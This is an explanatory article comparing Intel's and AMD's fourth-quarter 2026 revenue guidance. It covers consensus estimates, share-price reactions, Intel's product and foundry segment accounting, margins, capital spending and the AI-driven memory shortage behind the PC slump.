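# Intel's fourth-quarter 2026 outlook compared with AMD's $17 billion guidance

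## What Intel and AMD forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026

Intel forecast revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026. AMD forecast about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%. If both companies finish inside their ranges, AMD's quarterly revenue will exceed Intel's for the first time.

Intel and AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) are American chipmakers based in Santa Clara, California. They are the main suppliers of x86 processors, the general-purpose chips inside most PCs and a large share of data center servers. Intel sells Core processors for PCs and Xeon processors for servers. AMD sells Ryzen for PCs and EPYC for servers, as well as Instinct accelerators, which are chips designed for AI computation. Intel makes most of its chips in its own factories, while AMD pays other companies to manufacture the chips it designs. Intel has long been the larger company. For 2025,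 Intel reported revenue of $52.9 billion and AMD (2026) reported $34.6 billion.

### The two statements

Guidance, or outlook, is management's published estimate of a company's next results, not a commitment. Listed companies in the United States usually give it when they report the quarter just ended.

On October 29, 2026, Intel forecast its fourth-quarter revenue, gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products sold), and earnings per share. The midpoint of its revenue range is $15.5 billion (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*).

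AMD gave its guidance the following Tuesday, November 3, after the US market closed. The guidance covers revenue, gross margin and operating expenses, according to *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), a results report from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

AMD made its announcement on Tuesday, November 3, in US time, but much of the coverage is dated November 4. This is partly because of time zones. 凤凰网 dates the release to November 4 in Beijing, which is 13 hours ahead of New York at that time of year. Other outlets published the next day. Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time* appeared on November 4 and places the announcement late on Tuesday.

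| | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | October 29, 2026 | November 3, 2026 |
| Revenue range | $15.0–16.0 billion | $16.49–17.51 billion |
| Midpoint | $15.5 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.5 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Midpoint against third quarter | −6% | +27% |
| Revenue in fourth quarter of 2025 | $13.7 billion | $10.3 billion |
| Midpoint against a year earlier | +13% | +66% |
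| Gross margin | 37.1% GAAP, 38.0% non-GAAP | about 55% non-GAAP |
| Other profit measure | Earnings per share of $0.10 GAAP, $0.25 non-GAAP | Operating expenses of about $3.75 billion, non-GAAP |
| Analysts' consensus for revenue | about $17.0–17.1 billion | $16.2 billion |

The fairest single numbers to compare are the midpoints of the two guidance ranges. Intel's midpoint is $15.5 billion, which is $1.5 billion below AMD's $17 billion. Headlines that set "$15–16 billion" beside "$17 billion" can lead readers to subtract the top of Intel's range from the middle of AMD's, which gives a gap of only $1 billion.

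The midpoint of Intel's revenue forecast is 6% below the third quarter (a sequential decline) but 13% above the fourth quarter of 2025 (year-on-year growth). Even the top of Intel's range is below its third-quarter revenue. The year-earlier figure needs no correction for the sale of Altera, Intel's programmable-chip business, because the sale closed in the third quarter of 2025 and Intel (2025) had already left Altera out of its fourth-quarter guidance. AMD forecasts both sequential and year-on-year growth.

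### GAAP, non-GAAP and the calendar

GAAP results follow US accounting rules, known as generally accepted accounting principles. Non-GAAP results are the company's own version, which leaves out items such as stock pay. Each company forecast a single revenue figure, so the choice of measure doesn't affect the $1.5 billion gap, but it greatly affects profit. Intel expects to earn 10 cents a share under GAAP and 25 cents non-GAAP. In the third quarter, its GAAP figure was higher, at 60 cents a share compared with 52 cents non-GAAP.

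AMD's third-quarter earnings were $1.46 a share under GAAP and $2.09 non-GAAP. Part of the difference came from a $1.097 billion change in the value of warrants held by customers, which are rights to buy AMD shares (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). Intel's non-GAAP figure is therefore not directly comparable with AMD's GAAP figure.

Earnings per share are a poor basis for comparing the two companies because Intel has far more shares. Dividing each company's third-quarter non-GAAP net income by its earnings per share gives roughly 5.4 billion shares for Intel and 1.7 billion for AMD, so the same total profit would be about three times as large per share at AMD.

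Gross profit in dollars is a better guide, and it can be calculated from both forecasts. On the non-GAAP measure, 38.0% of Intel's $15.5 billion is $5.9 billion, and 55% of AMD's $17.0 billion is $9.35 billion. The difference of about $3.5 billion is more than twice the difference in revenue, partly because of the cost of Intel's factories. AMD's guidance also includes operating expenses of $3.75 billion, which would leave operating income of about $5.6 billion, or 33% of revenue, up from $3.9 billion, or 29%, in the third quarter.

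The forecasts also cover the same weeks. Intel's third quarter ended on September 26, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026), and AMD's ended the same day, according to Dina's *AMD expects to outsell Intel for the first time* (2026). Both companies' fourth quarters end thirteen weeks later, on December 26, 2026.

### How far apart the ranges are

AMD's forecast of $17.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, gives a range of $16.49 billion to $17.51 billion. Intel's range is about as wide, extending $0.5 billion, or 3.2%, either side of its midpoint.

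| Case | AMD | Intel | AMD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest: AMD at its low end, Intel at its high end | $16.49 billion | $16.00 billion | $0.49 billion |
| Both at their midpoints | $17.00 billion | $15.50 billion | $1.50 billion |
| Widest: AMD at its high end, Intel at its low end | $17.51 billion | $15.00 billion | $2.51 billion |

The ranges do not overlap, so Intel can stay ahead only if at least one of the companies finishes outside its guidance. If Intel reached the top of its range, AMD would have to miss its midpoint by 5.9% for Intel to tie, about twice the shortfall AMD's guidance allows for. Intel would have to beat the top of its range by $1 billion to tie if AMD hit its midpoint.

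It is not unusual for revenue to fall outside guidance, and neither company gives a probability that it will land within the range. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said third-quarter revenue came in above the high end of AMD's guidance. David Zinsner, Intel's chief financial officer, said Intel's third-quarter revenue also beat its guidance. A year earlier, Intel forecast $12.8 billion to $13.8 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025 and reported $13.7 billion, near the top of the range. Another beat would narrow the gap between the two companies if it came from Intel, or widen it if it came from AMD.

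Intel's forecast also reflects an October explosion at its factory in Kiryat Gat, Israel, which killed two workers and led to a shutdown. John Pitzer, Intel's head of investor relations, said this lowered the fourth-quarter forecast by $300 million, according to MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026). Without that reduction, Intel's range would be $15.3–16.3 billion. The top would still be $0.19 billion below AMD's low end, so the accident alone does not explain why AMD's forecast is now higher than Intel's.

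### What analysts had expected

Consensus is the average of analysts' forecasts, compiled by a data firm such as LSEG or FactSet. The firms survey different groups of analysts, so small differences between their averages are normal.

The LSEG consensus for AMD's fourth quarter was $16.2 billion, according to CNBC, as cited by Dina. The midpoint of AMD's guidance is about 5% higher, and the low end of its range is also above the consensus.

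The reports give different consensus figures for Intel. MarketWatch gives a FactSet consensus of $17.1 billion, EconoTimes' *Intel Forecasts Fourth-Quarter EPS Below Consensus After Q3 Beat* (2026) gives $17.018 billion, and TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026) gives about $17 billion. But Martin (2026), in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* for the trade publication CRN, puts the average at $15.61 billion.

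With a Wall Street consensus of $15.61 billion, the midpoint of Intel's revenue forecast would be only $0.11 billion short. With a consensus of $17.0–17.1 billion, the shortfall is $1.5–1.6 billion, or about 9%.

The higher revenue figure is the one to use because three accounts agree on it to within $0.1 billion, while Martin, in CRN, names no data firm for the lower one. The sources nearly agree on earnings. Martin puts Intel's forecast of 25 cents a share 19 cents below the average estimate, which implies a consensus of 44 cents, and EconoTimes gives 43 cents.

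These averages also help to explain why AMD's lead came as a surprise. Just before each company reported, analysts expected about $17.1 billion from Intel and $16.2 billion from AMD, which would have left Intel $0.9 billion ahead. The guidance puts AMD $1.5 billion ahead at the midpoints. Of that $2.4 billion swing, $1.6 billion comes from Intel's shortfall and $0.8 billion from AMD's better forecast. (The split is approximate, since the two averages come from different data firms.)

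Intel's revenue was $3.1 billion higher than AMD's in the third quarter. The forecasts put AMD $1.5 billion ahead in the fourth, a swing of $4.6 billion. AMD's expected growth accounts for $3.6 billion of that swing and Intel's expected decline for $1.0 billion. Analysts had already counted on most of AMD's growth, which comes mainly from data centers, but not on a decline at Intel, which the company blames on a weak PC market. Even if Intel repeated its third-quarter revenue, the midpoint of AMD's forecast would be about $0.5 billion higher.

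### Whether it would be the first time

AMD forecast only its own revenue. The statements that Su and Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, issued with the results are about AMD's growth and do not mention Intel. Tom's Hardware compared the two companies' guidance and concluded that AMD would move ahead "for the first time in history". Dina credits the comparison to that article. A headline such as "AMD expects to outsell Intel" therefore combines two separate forecasts into a prediction that AMD did not make.

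Recent results support the claim that AMD's quarterly revenue would exceed Intel's for the first time. In the third quarter of 2025, Intel had revenue of $13.7 billion, while AMD (2025) reported $9.2 billion. In the fourth quarter, Intel again had $13.7 billion and AMD had $10.3 billion. For the first quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) reported $10.3 billion, less than the $11.7 billion at the bottom of Intel's guidance for that quarter. In the second quarter, AMD (2026) reported $11.5 billion. If Intel had been behind AMD that quarter, it would have had to grow more than 40% to reach its third-quarter revenue of $16.5 billion, and no account of its results describes such a jump. In the third quarter, Intel was ahead by $3.1 billion.

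It is easier to rule out that AMD's revenue exceeded Intel's in earlier quarters. AMD described its $9.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 as a record, while Intel averaged $13.2 billion a quarter in 2025 and its annual revenue was flat on 2024. For the decades before that, the claim about "history" relies on Tom's Hardware's account, though the companies' relative size gives no reason to doubt it.

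The claim covers only total revenue in a single quarter, which has not ended. AMD's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026, plus the midpoint of its fourth-quarter guidance, comes to $52.2 billion, slightly less than Intel's revenue for 2025. The claim cannot be confirmed until the fourth-quarter results are published. AMD reported its fourth-quarter 2025 results on February 3, 2026, and on a similar schedule would report its fourth-quarter 2026 results in early February 2027.

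### How the shares moved

Both companies reported after regular trading closed, so each company's share price moved twice in response to its forecast, first in after-hours trading that evening, when fewer shares change hands, and again in the next full session. News reports often quote the after-hours move as if it were the final result.

Intel's shares fell by around 16% in after-hours trading on October 29, according to Martin. The next morning they were at $65.70, down $26.37 from the previous close, according to market data in Dow Jones' *Intel Down Over 28%, on Track for Record Percent Decrease* (2026). They closed on October 30 at $65.76, down almost 29% from the previous day's close.

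Reports also differ on how unusual the fall was. Dow Jones reported that it was on course to be the largest one-day percentage drop on record, but its data begin in March 1980. TechSpot cites a Yahoo Finance count of closing prices back to 1973, which shows one larger drop, in July 1974, so the fall was the worst since then. The shares had nearly quadrupled between January and late June, and even after the drop they were well above where they had started the year.

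AMD's shares also fell on October 30, by more than 9% during the morning, before AMD had published any results. Investors were reacting to Intel's warning about the PC market, where AMD also sells. StockStory's *AMD (NASDAQ:AMD) surprises with Q3 sales, stock soars* (2026) lists the share price at $483.90 on November 3, up 3.65% on the day.

AMD issued its guidance that evening, and its shares rose as high as $555 in after-hours trading, as 每日经济新闻's *AMD美股盘后一度涨超14%* (2026) reported. That peak was 14.7% above $483.90. On November 4, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in the headline of an updated story, *KI-Boom heizt AMD-Wachstum weiter an* (2026), that the shares were losing ground.

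## Which Intel revenue to count: products, foundry and the company total

Intel's fourth-quarter revenue forecast is for the whole company. Intel also publishes revenue for its individual businesses, and those figures add up to far more than the company total. In the third quarter of 2026, Intel Products, its chip design and sales business, had revenue of $15.4 billion, and Intel Foundry, its manufacturing business, had $6.7 billion, while the company's total was $16.5 billion.

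### Why Intel reports two businesses

A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. A "fabless" company designs chips but owns no factories. Intel does both kinds of work, and since 2024 it has reported them as if a fabless company and a foundry were trading with each other. According to Intel's first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026), the chief executive uses each segment's revenue and operating profit to judge its performance and allocate resources.

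Intel's manufacturing business, Foundry, charges its design business, Products, in stages. Foundry makes wafers, discs of silicon that each carry many chips. Ownership generally passes to Products once Foundry has tested the chips on the finished wafer, and Foundry then books a sale. It books more revenue as it packages and tests the individual chips. Intel aims to set these internal prices close to market rates. Products treats the charges as a cost, alongside its payments to the outside manufacturers that make some of Intel's chips. Intel as a company receives no money from these chips until Products sells them to a customer such as a PC maker.

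AMD has no factory business. Its main manufacturer is TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the largest contract chipmaker. Suppose a processor sells for $100 and the manufacturer charges $40 to make it. If AMD sells the processor, it reports $100 in revenue and TSMC reports $40 in its own accounts. If Intel makes and sells it, Intel's Products business reports $100 and its Foundry business reports $40. Intel then subtracts the $40 to get its company total, a step called the intersegment elimination. AMD's business lines add up to its total without this step.

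Foundry's revenue can also grow much faster than Intel's sales to customers. It rose 16% between the second and third quarters, while Products grew 2%. One likely reason is that Intel moved more of its PC chips to 18A, its newest manufacturing process. 18A chips made up under 5% of PC processor revenue in the first quarter and about one-third in the third quarter, according to ZDNet Korea's report on Intel's earnings call, *인텔, 3분기 매출 증가에도 주가 급락...PC 침체 4분기 전망이 발목* (권, 2026).

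### From the segments to the company total

The table below shows the calculation for each quarter of 2026 so far. The first-quarter figures come from Intel's filing, the second-quarter figures from its July results (Intel, 2026), and the main third-quarter figures from Blackwood.

| Billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Products | 12.8 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
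| Intel Foundry | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Other businesses | 0.6 | 0.7 | about 0.7 |
| Intersegment eliminations | −5.3 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| **Company total** | **13.6** | **16.1** | **16.5** |

(Rounding leaves the first-quarter column $0.1 billion short.)

The other businesses include Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and IMS, which makes equipment for chip production. Their third-quarter figure is what remains after subtracting the other lines, so rounding could shift it by $0.1 billion or more.

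Intel's total revenue for the third quarter was $16.5 billion, $3.1 billion more than AMD's $13.4 billion. A common mistake is to add Products and Foundry revenue, which gives $22.1 billion. That is $5.6 billion too high because it counts $6.3 billion of internal sales twice and leaves out $0.7 billion from other businesses. It would also overstate Intel's lead over AMD as $8.7 billion.

Foundry's reported revenue adds little to Intel's total, as analysts' forecasts for the same quarter show. Analysts had expected $6.1 billion from Foundry and $15.5 billion from Products, according to ServerNews' *Акции Intel обрушились более чем на 30 %* (2026). Foundry beat its forecast by $0.6 billion and Products missed its forecast by $0.1 billion, but Intel's total of $16.51 billion almost exactly matched the $16.5 billion forecast because nearly all of Foundry's extra revenue came from inside Intel.

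Martin describes the eliminations as transactions with design units that reserve manufacturing capacity. Intel defines them more narrowly, as sales of wafers and services that Foundry has already delivered.

Intel's total revenue was also higher than AMD's earlier in the year, by about $3.3 billion in the first quarter and $4.6 billion in the second.

### How much Foundry earns from outside customers

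Intel gives Foundry's outside revenue in the note on operating segments, in the paragraph that defines Foundry's revenue, but not in the segment table. It was $174 million in the first quarter, up from $31 million a year earlier. It was $293 million in the second quarter, according to the next filing, quoted by LaPedus (2026) in *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*. For the third quarter, 권 reports $411 million, some of it from a one-off customer program.

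The segment figures offer a quick check. Foundry's $6.7 billion less $0.4 billion of outside revenue leaves $6.3 billion, the amount Intel eliminated.

Outside customers supplied about 6% of Foundry's third-quarter revenue, up from 3% in the first quarter. They supplied 2.5% of Intel's total revenue. Outside revenue has been rising by more than $100 million a quarter, but the one-off program makes it unsafe to assume that this pace will continue.

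### Three ways to compare Intel with AMD

| Intel figure | Question it answers | Third quarter: Intel and AMD | Fourth-quarter midpoints: Intel and AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company total | Which company sells more to outside customers? | $16.5 billion and $13.4 billion | $15.5 billion and $17.0 billion |
| Intel Products | Which company sells more chips of its own design? | $15.4 billion and $13.4 billion | about $14.5 billion (estimate) and $17.0 billion |
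| Foundry's outside revenue | How much does Intel earn by manufacturing for others? | $0.4 billion; AMD has no such business | no forecast |

The company total is the right figure for testing the claim that AMD will overtake Intel, because it includes only outside revenue. Eliminations remove all sales between parts of Intel.

Intel's Products business is more comparable to AMD than Intel as a whole is, because both Products and AMD design the chips they sell and pay for manufacturing. The match is imperfect because AMD's total includes all its businesses, while Products leaves out Mobileye. Intel gives no forecast by segment. If Products again makes up 93% of Intel's revenue, as it did in the third quarter, it will have revenue of about $14.5 billion at the midpoint of Intel's outlook. AMD's lead would then be $2.5 billion, compared with $1.5 billion over Intel as a whole.

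AMD would lead in the fourth quarter whether Intel is measured by Products revenue or by its company total, although Intel led on both measures in the third. Intel's forecast total is below AMD's guidance, and Products revenue is only part of that total. Intel would stay ahead only if Products and Foundry revenue were mistakenly added together. That sum comes to about $20.8 billion when scaled down in line with Intel's forecast.

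### What the revenue earns

The forecast gross margins, 38.0% for Intel and about 55% for AMD, reflect different kinds of cost. AMD's costs include its payments to TSMC, which cover part of TSMC's factory costs and profit. Intel doesn't pay that profit on the chips it makes itself, but it bears the full cost of its factories, however busy they are.

Much of that cost is depreciation, the charge that spreads the price of a building or machine over its working life. Intel recorded $5.9 billion of depreciation in the first half of 2026, about 20% of revenue, and estimates that Foundry accounts for the substantial majority. Depreciation is added to the cost of each chip during manufacturing, and the total does not fall when customers buy fewer PCs.

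Intel's weakness is in foundry, which had an operating loss of about $1.9 billion in the third quarter. Products made an operating profit of about $5.3 billion, or 34% of the segment's revenue, based on the segment profits that 권 reports. AMD's non-GAAP operating margin for the quarter was 29%, while Blackwood puts Intel's at 19.6% for the whole company.

Products' 34% margin depends on the prices Foundry charges, which Intel sets. If Foundry had charged $1.9 billion more, it would have broken even and Products' margin would have been about 22%, with no change in Intel's total profit. The 34% therefore does not prove that Intel's design business is more profitable than AMD's. The company-wide margin is the safer comparison, and AMD's is higher.

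Foundry's loss shrank from $2.4 billion in the first quarter to $2.1 billion in the second. Since the first quarter, Intel has cut the cost of making wafers by about 40% on 18A and about 15% on Intel 3, the process used for its main server chips. In the third quarter, Foundry's revenue rose by $0.9 billion, but its loss narrowed by only $236 million. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that the savings are reaching individual products and the foundry business at different speeds.

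### Why Intel's margin is set to fall

Intel forecasts a non-GAAP gross margin of 38.0% for the fourth quarter, down 6.1 percentage points from 44.1% in the third. Intel attributes 2 of those points to the Kiryat Gat factory shutdown (Ehsan, 2026, *Intel Just Warned It Probably Won’t Generate Free Cash Flow Next Year*). Weak PC demand also leaves Intel with fewer sales to cover the cost of its factories.

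Lower revenue explains only part of the expected fall in margin. Intel's non-GAAP cost of sales was about $9.2 billion in the third quarter. If it stayed there while revenue dropped to $15.5 billion, the margin would be 40.5%. The 38.0% margin Intel expects implies costs of $9.6 billion, about $0.4 billion more than in the third quarter, despite $1 billion less revenue. The shutdown accounts for part of the increase. A larger share of chips from newer processes, which usually cost more to make at first, could account for some of the rest.

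Intel expects its margin to return to where it was a year earlier, when it reported 37.9%. The forecast may be cautious, since Intel beat its third-quarter forecast of 42.0% by 2.1 points, helped by lower wafer costs and a more profitable mix of products. Zinsner said Intel had exceeded its guidance for eight quarters in a row.

### Where the cash goes

Free cash flow is the cash a business has left from its operations after capital spending, which for Intel mostly means factories and equipment. It can differ greatly from profit, because a company pays for a machine when it buys it but charges the cost against profit over several years.

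Intel plans gross capital spending of $20 billion in 2026, nearly a third of its revenue for the year if fourth-quarter revenue matches the midpoint of its forecast. In the first half, Intel's operations generated $8.1 billion in cash, and it paid $7.6 billion for property, plant and equipment. If the $20 billion counts the same payments, more than $12 billion of it falls in the second half.

Intel's operations generated $5.1 billion in cash in the third quarter. Adjusted free cash flow, as Intel defines it, was $1.6 billion, up from $0.9 billion a year earlier. But Zinsner warned on the October 29 earnings call that free cash flow will probably not be positive in 2027. He expects capital spending to rise strongly that year, though he gave no amount, and called 2027 "basically a knothole" that Intel has to get through. Intel has already committed much of the money. Ehsan reports that its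 firm orders for equipment rose nearly 40% in a single quarter.

Intel prepared for this by selling $23 billion of new shares in August, which helped lift its cash and short-term investments from about $30 billion at the end of June to about $54 billion. It can therefore afford a year of negative cash flow, but its existing shareholders now own a smaller percentage of the company.

Some of Intel's earlier funding came from partners who took a share in its factories. In April, Intel paid about $14.2 billion to buy out the investment firm Apollo's 49% interest in a venture with rights to the output of Intel's Irish factory. Brookfield, another investment firm, is still Intel's partner in two Arizona factories.

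AMD's latest results also show free cash flow down by almost two thirds. The drop probably comes from buying inventory, because AMD expects 27% more revenue next quarter and has to order and pay for many of the chips before its customers pay. It can't come from building chip factories, since AMD owns none. AMD gets its cash back when the chips sell, but Intel's new factories will take years to pay for themselves, and will do so only if Intel can fill them.

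### The case for owning factories, and the doubts

Intel's first argument is that owning factories gives it control over supply. It can decide which chips to make and when to expand, while AMD competes with TSMC's other customers for manufacturing capacity. In Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive, listed Intel's manufacturing network, x86 processors and packaging technology as three strategic assets. Better factory output also adds to sales. Zinsner credited higher yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) and faster production for some of the extra volume in the second quarter.

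Ownership has not freed Intel from shortages, however. Tan said he was disappointed that Intel could not meet customers' demand in the third quarter.

The second argument is that outside customers will help pay for the factories. Intel is offering them two processes in particular. 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, entered risk production in the second quarter, an early stage of manufacturing before full volume. Intel is preparing 14A, the next generation, for production in 2028. In October, Intel gave some outside customers version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, the files and rules engineers need to design chips for a process.

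Tan said two strategically important customers are interested in 18A-P and that Intel is in talks with several more about 14A and packaging. Ehsan reports that Tan expects a couple of customers to be "ready to announce" within two quarters. Tan named none and, according to Martin, said foundries do not normally disclose such details. Confidentiality is a fair reason not to name them, but investors cannot check the claim without that information.

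In a research note quoted by LaPedus, KeyBanc Capital Markets analyst John Vinh wrote that supply-chain contacts point to Apple as a customer for both 18A and 14A, and that Intel has probably also won work from Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. The companies have not confirmed this, and LaPedus says it is unclear whether they would be buying manufacturing, packaging or both. Packaging is the smaller commitment, since a customer can have its chips made elsewhere and use Intel only to assemble them.

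The strongest evidence against the plan is Foundry's record. By LaPedus's count, it had lost money for ten quarters in a row by the middle of 2026, a total of $28 billion. The third quarter makes that eleven quarters and about $30 billion. Outside sales would have to rise from $0.4 billion a quarter to $2.3 billion to cover the latest loss, even if the additional sales cost nothing to supply, so much of the improvement will have to come from internal savings.

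In its first-quarter filing, Intel warned that it might pause or abandon 14A if it could not secure enough committed demand from outside customers and its own products. By July, it had dropped the reference to a pause and listed only the risks of pursuing 14A and winning customers for it. The change suggests that Intel is more confident, but it has still not announced a major customer.

Selling the factories would also be costly. Intel has given the US government warrants to buy up to 241 million shares at $20 each, but the government can use them only if Intel's stake in the foundry business falls below 51%. At the October 30 closing price of $65.76, exercising them all would gain the government about $11 billion at other shareholders' expense. Intel does not expect that to happen.

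Vinh's list of likely foundry customers also includes AMD. If AMD bought manufacturing or packaging from Intel, its payments would be external revenue for Foundry and would count toward Intel's company total.

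## The PC businesses of the two companies

PCs bring in about half of Intel's revenue but less than a quarter of AMD's, so a falling PC market costs Intel more. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue at Intel's Client Computing and Physical AI Group (CCPG), which sells mainly PC processors, fell 5% from a year earlier to $8.1 billion. AMD's client business, which sells Ryzen processors, grew 7% to $2.95 billion.

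### What each PC business includes

AMD reports client and gaming as one segment, but it also gives revenue for each. The table uses Blackwood's figures for both companies.

| Business line | Third-quarter revenue | Change on the year | Share of company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel CCPG | $8.1 billion | −5% | 49% |
| AMD client | $2.95 billion | +7% | 22% |
| AMD gaming | $0.77 billion | −40% | 6% |
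| AMD client and gaming combined | $3.72 billion | −8% | 28% |

A year earlier, CCPG made up about 62% of Intel's revenue, and the client business made up about 30% of AMD's. Both percentages have since fallen, mainly because data center sales have grown fast.

AMD's gaming business sells Radeon graphics cards and semi-custom chips, which it designs for specific customers' devices. TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026) lists Sony's PlayStation 5 and Microsoft's Xbox Series X and S among those devices, along with handheld PCs such as Valve's Steam Deck. Intel has no comparable console business. CCPG has an additional business line, physical AI, which is AI that runs in robots and other machines.

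AMD's client revenue is therefore the closest match for CCPG. It rose by about $0.2 billion, while AMD's gaming revenue fell by about $0.5 billion. Together they make up a segment that fell 8%, compared with 5% for CCPG, which could make AMD's PC business look like the weaker of the two. Anyone using the combined segment for comparison should state that it includes consoles and graphics cards.

Profit is harder to separate, because AMD reports operating income only for the combined segment. It fell by about a third, from $867 million (21% of the segment's revenue) to $573 million (15%) in the year to the third quarter, so the downturn in consumer hardware has affected AMD too. CCPG made $2.3 billion, or 28% of its revenue, according to 권.

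Intel also depends more on its PC business for profit. CCPG earned about 43% of Intel Products' operating profit, while client and gaming together earned about 15% of AMD's non-GAAP operating profit.

### How AI data centers reduce PC sales

PC makers compete with AI data centers for memory chips, which hold the data a computer is working on. The data centers need huge quantities of these chips, and only a few manufacturers make them. New memory factories take years to build, so supply cannot quickly catch up. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

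PC makers then pay more for the memory that is left and raise their prices to cover at least part of the cost. Martin (2026) reports in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* that Intel's Lip-Bu Tan said PC prices had risen "significantly" and put more pressure on limited IT budgets. The research firm Counterpoint found that higher prices also made it harder for consumers to justify replacing a PC, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026).

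Almost every PC has one main processor, so each PC that a manufacturer doesn't build means one fewer processor sold. Tan said customers had pointed to the availability of memory as well as its price. A PC maker that cannot get enough memory cannot finish the computer, even for a buyer willing to pay. Intel and AMD could cut their processor prices to offset some of the increase in memory prices, but that would not increase the supply of memory.

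The data center operators whose demand causes the shortage also buy Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC server processors, so the AI boom reduces both companies' PC sales while increasing their server sales.

### How far PC shipments have fallen

The decline was fairly mild until the summer. Global PC shipments fell 4% in the second quarter, according to Counterpoint data cited in *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance* (Wheatley, 2026). Counterpoint estimates that they fell 21% in the third quarter, to 57 million. Gartner, another research firm, has a preliminary estimate of 55.4 million, down 22.4%.

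The two third-quarter estimates are within 3% of each other, and both imply that manufacturers shipped 15 to 16 million fewer PCs than a year earlier. Gartner said shipments had fallen to levels last seen in early 2023. It blamed the decline on higher memory and storage costs, scarce components and a smaller choice of affordable PCs.

Forecasters expect the decline to continue:

| Forecaster | Period | Expected change in PC shipments on the year |
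|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | Fourth quarter of 2026 | −27% |
| Intel | Second half of 2026 | more than −20% |
| Intel | 2026 | about −12% |
| IDC | 2026 | about −14% |
| Intel | 2027 | about −10% |
| IDC | 2027 | a further fall |

Intel gave its forecasts with its results on October 29, according to 권. IDC's forecast for 2026, which Android Authority reported on December 3, is more pessimistic than Intel's.

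Intel's figures for 2026 put the fall at 12% for the whole year and 20% for the second half. If the two halves of 2025 were about equal, that means a fall of about 4% in the first half, which matches Counterpoint's estimate for the second quarter. Most of the year's decline has therefore come since the end of June.

Intel expects PC shipments to fall most steeply in the first half of 2027, which will be compared with the period before the slump. The second half will be compared with an already weak one, so a smaller year-on-year fall then would not necessarily mean that sales had recovered. If both of Intel's annual forecasts are right, PC makers will ship about 21% fewer PCs in 2027 than in 2025.

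### Why chip sales have lagged behind

Processor revenue has so far fallen much less than PC shipments. Intel's CCPG and AMD's client business together took in about $11.0 billion in the third quarter, 2% less than a year earlier, while PC shipments fell by more than a fifth.

One possible reason is that PC makers have cut back most on cheap models. These use cheap processors, so cutting them reduces the number of chips sold more than it reduces revenue. Gartner's remark about affordable PCs supports this. But there is still demand for cheap chips, since shipments of Intel's Core Series 3, a processor for entry-level PCs, rose about 70% from the second quarter, and Kwon reports that supplies have sold out.

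The timing of chip orders is another likely reason. PC makers buy processors before they build and sell the computers, so they can be left with too many when sales weaken. They then use up some of that stock before ordering more, so chip orders fall faster than PC sales.

Suppose a company sells 100 PCs a quarter and keeps 50 processors in stock, enough for half a quarter. If its sales drop to 80, it needs only 40 processors in stock, so it can use the other 10 and order only 70. Its PC sales have fallen 20%, but its processor orders have fallen 30%. If it had kept a full quarter's stock, its orders would have fallen 40%.

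The effect is temporary. If the company keeps selling 80 PCs a quarter, its orders return to 80 once its stock reaches the new level. A chipmaker's sales can therefore rise again while the PC market is still weak.

Tan's comments suggest this correction had begun by October. He said the PC slowdown had accelerated over the previous two months and that manufacturers were "aggressively managing inventory" to match weaker sales. Since Intel's third quarter ended on September 26, much of the effect would fall in the fourth quarter. But CCPG's third-quarter revenue was already down 9% from the second quarter, and Wheatley reports that it missed analysts' target.

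### What the companies expect in the fourth quarter

Intel expects client sales to fall 20% from the third quarter, according to Martin. He does not specify whether "client sales" means all of CCPG or only its PC chips, but the difference is probably small, since CCPG sells mainly PC processors. If the figure covers the whole group, the drop is about $1.6 billion.

A decline of that size would leave CCPG's revenue about 24% below the third quarter of 2025, close to the 27% year-on-year fall in PC shipments that Counterpoint forecasts for the fourth quarter. On these figures, Intel's PC revenue would be falling later than the PC market did.

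AMD also faces weaker PC sales in the fourth quarter, which data center growth will help offset, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Forecasts $17 Billion Quarter as Data-Center Growth Counters PC Slump* (2026). AMD gave no separate guidance for client or gaming. Jean Hu attributed the expected growth to data center products alone.

The PC downturn was one of the main topics on AMD's earnings call, according to *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. AMD's Lisa Su said there had been "a bit of a slowdown in the sell-through", meaning sales to the final customer. She expects consumers to be more sensitive to rising prices than other buyers. That is a particular risk for AMD's gaming business, because consumers buy most consoles and gaming graphics cards.

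The same percentage decline in PC revenue would reduce AMD's total revenue by a much smaller share than Intel's. A 20% fall in CCPG's revenue would equal about 10% of Intel's third-quarter total. A 20% fall in AMD's client revenue would equal about 4% of its total, or less than 6% if gaming revenue also fell by 20%.

Intel's factories widen the difference because their costs stay much the same when PC makers order fewer processors. AMD can order fewer chips from TSMC, although it may have committed to some of them in advance. Intel also cannot simply switch idle PC capacity to server chips, which it is short of, because its newest PC chips and its main server chips use different manufacturing processes.

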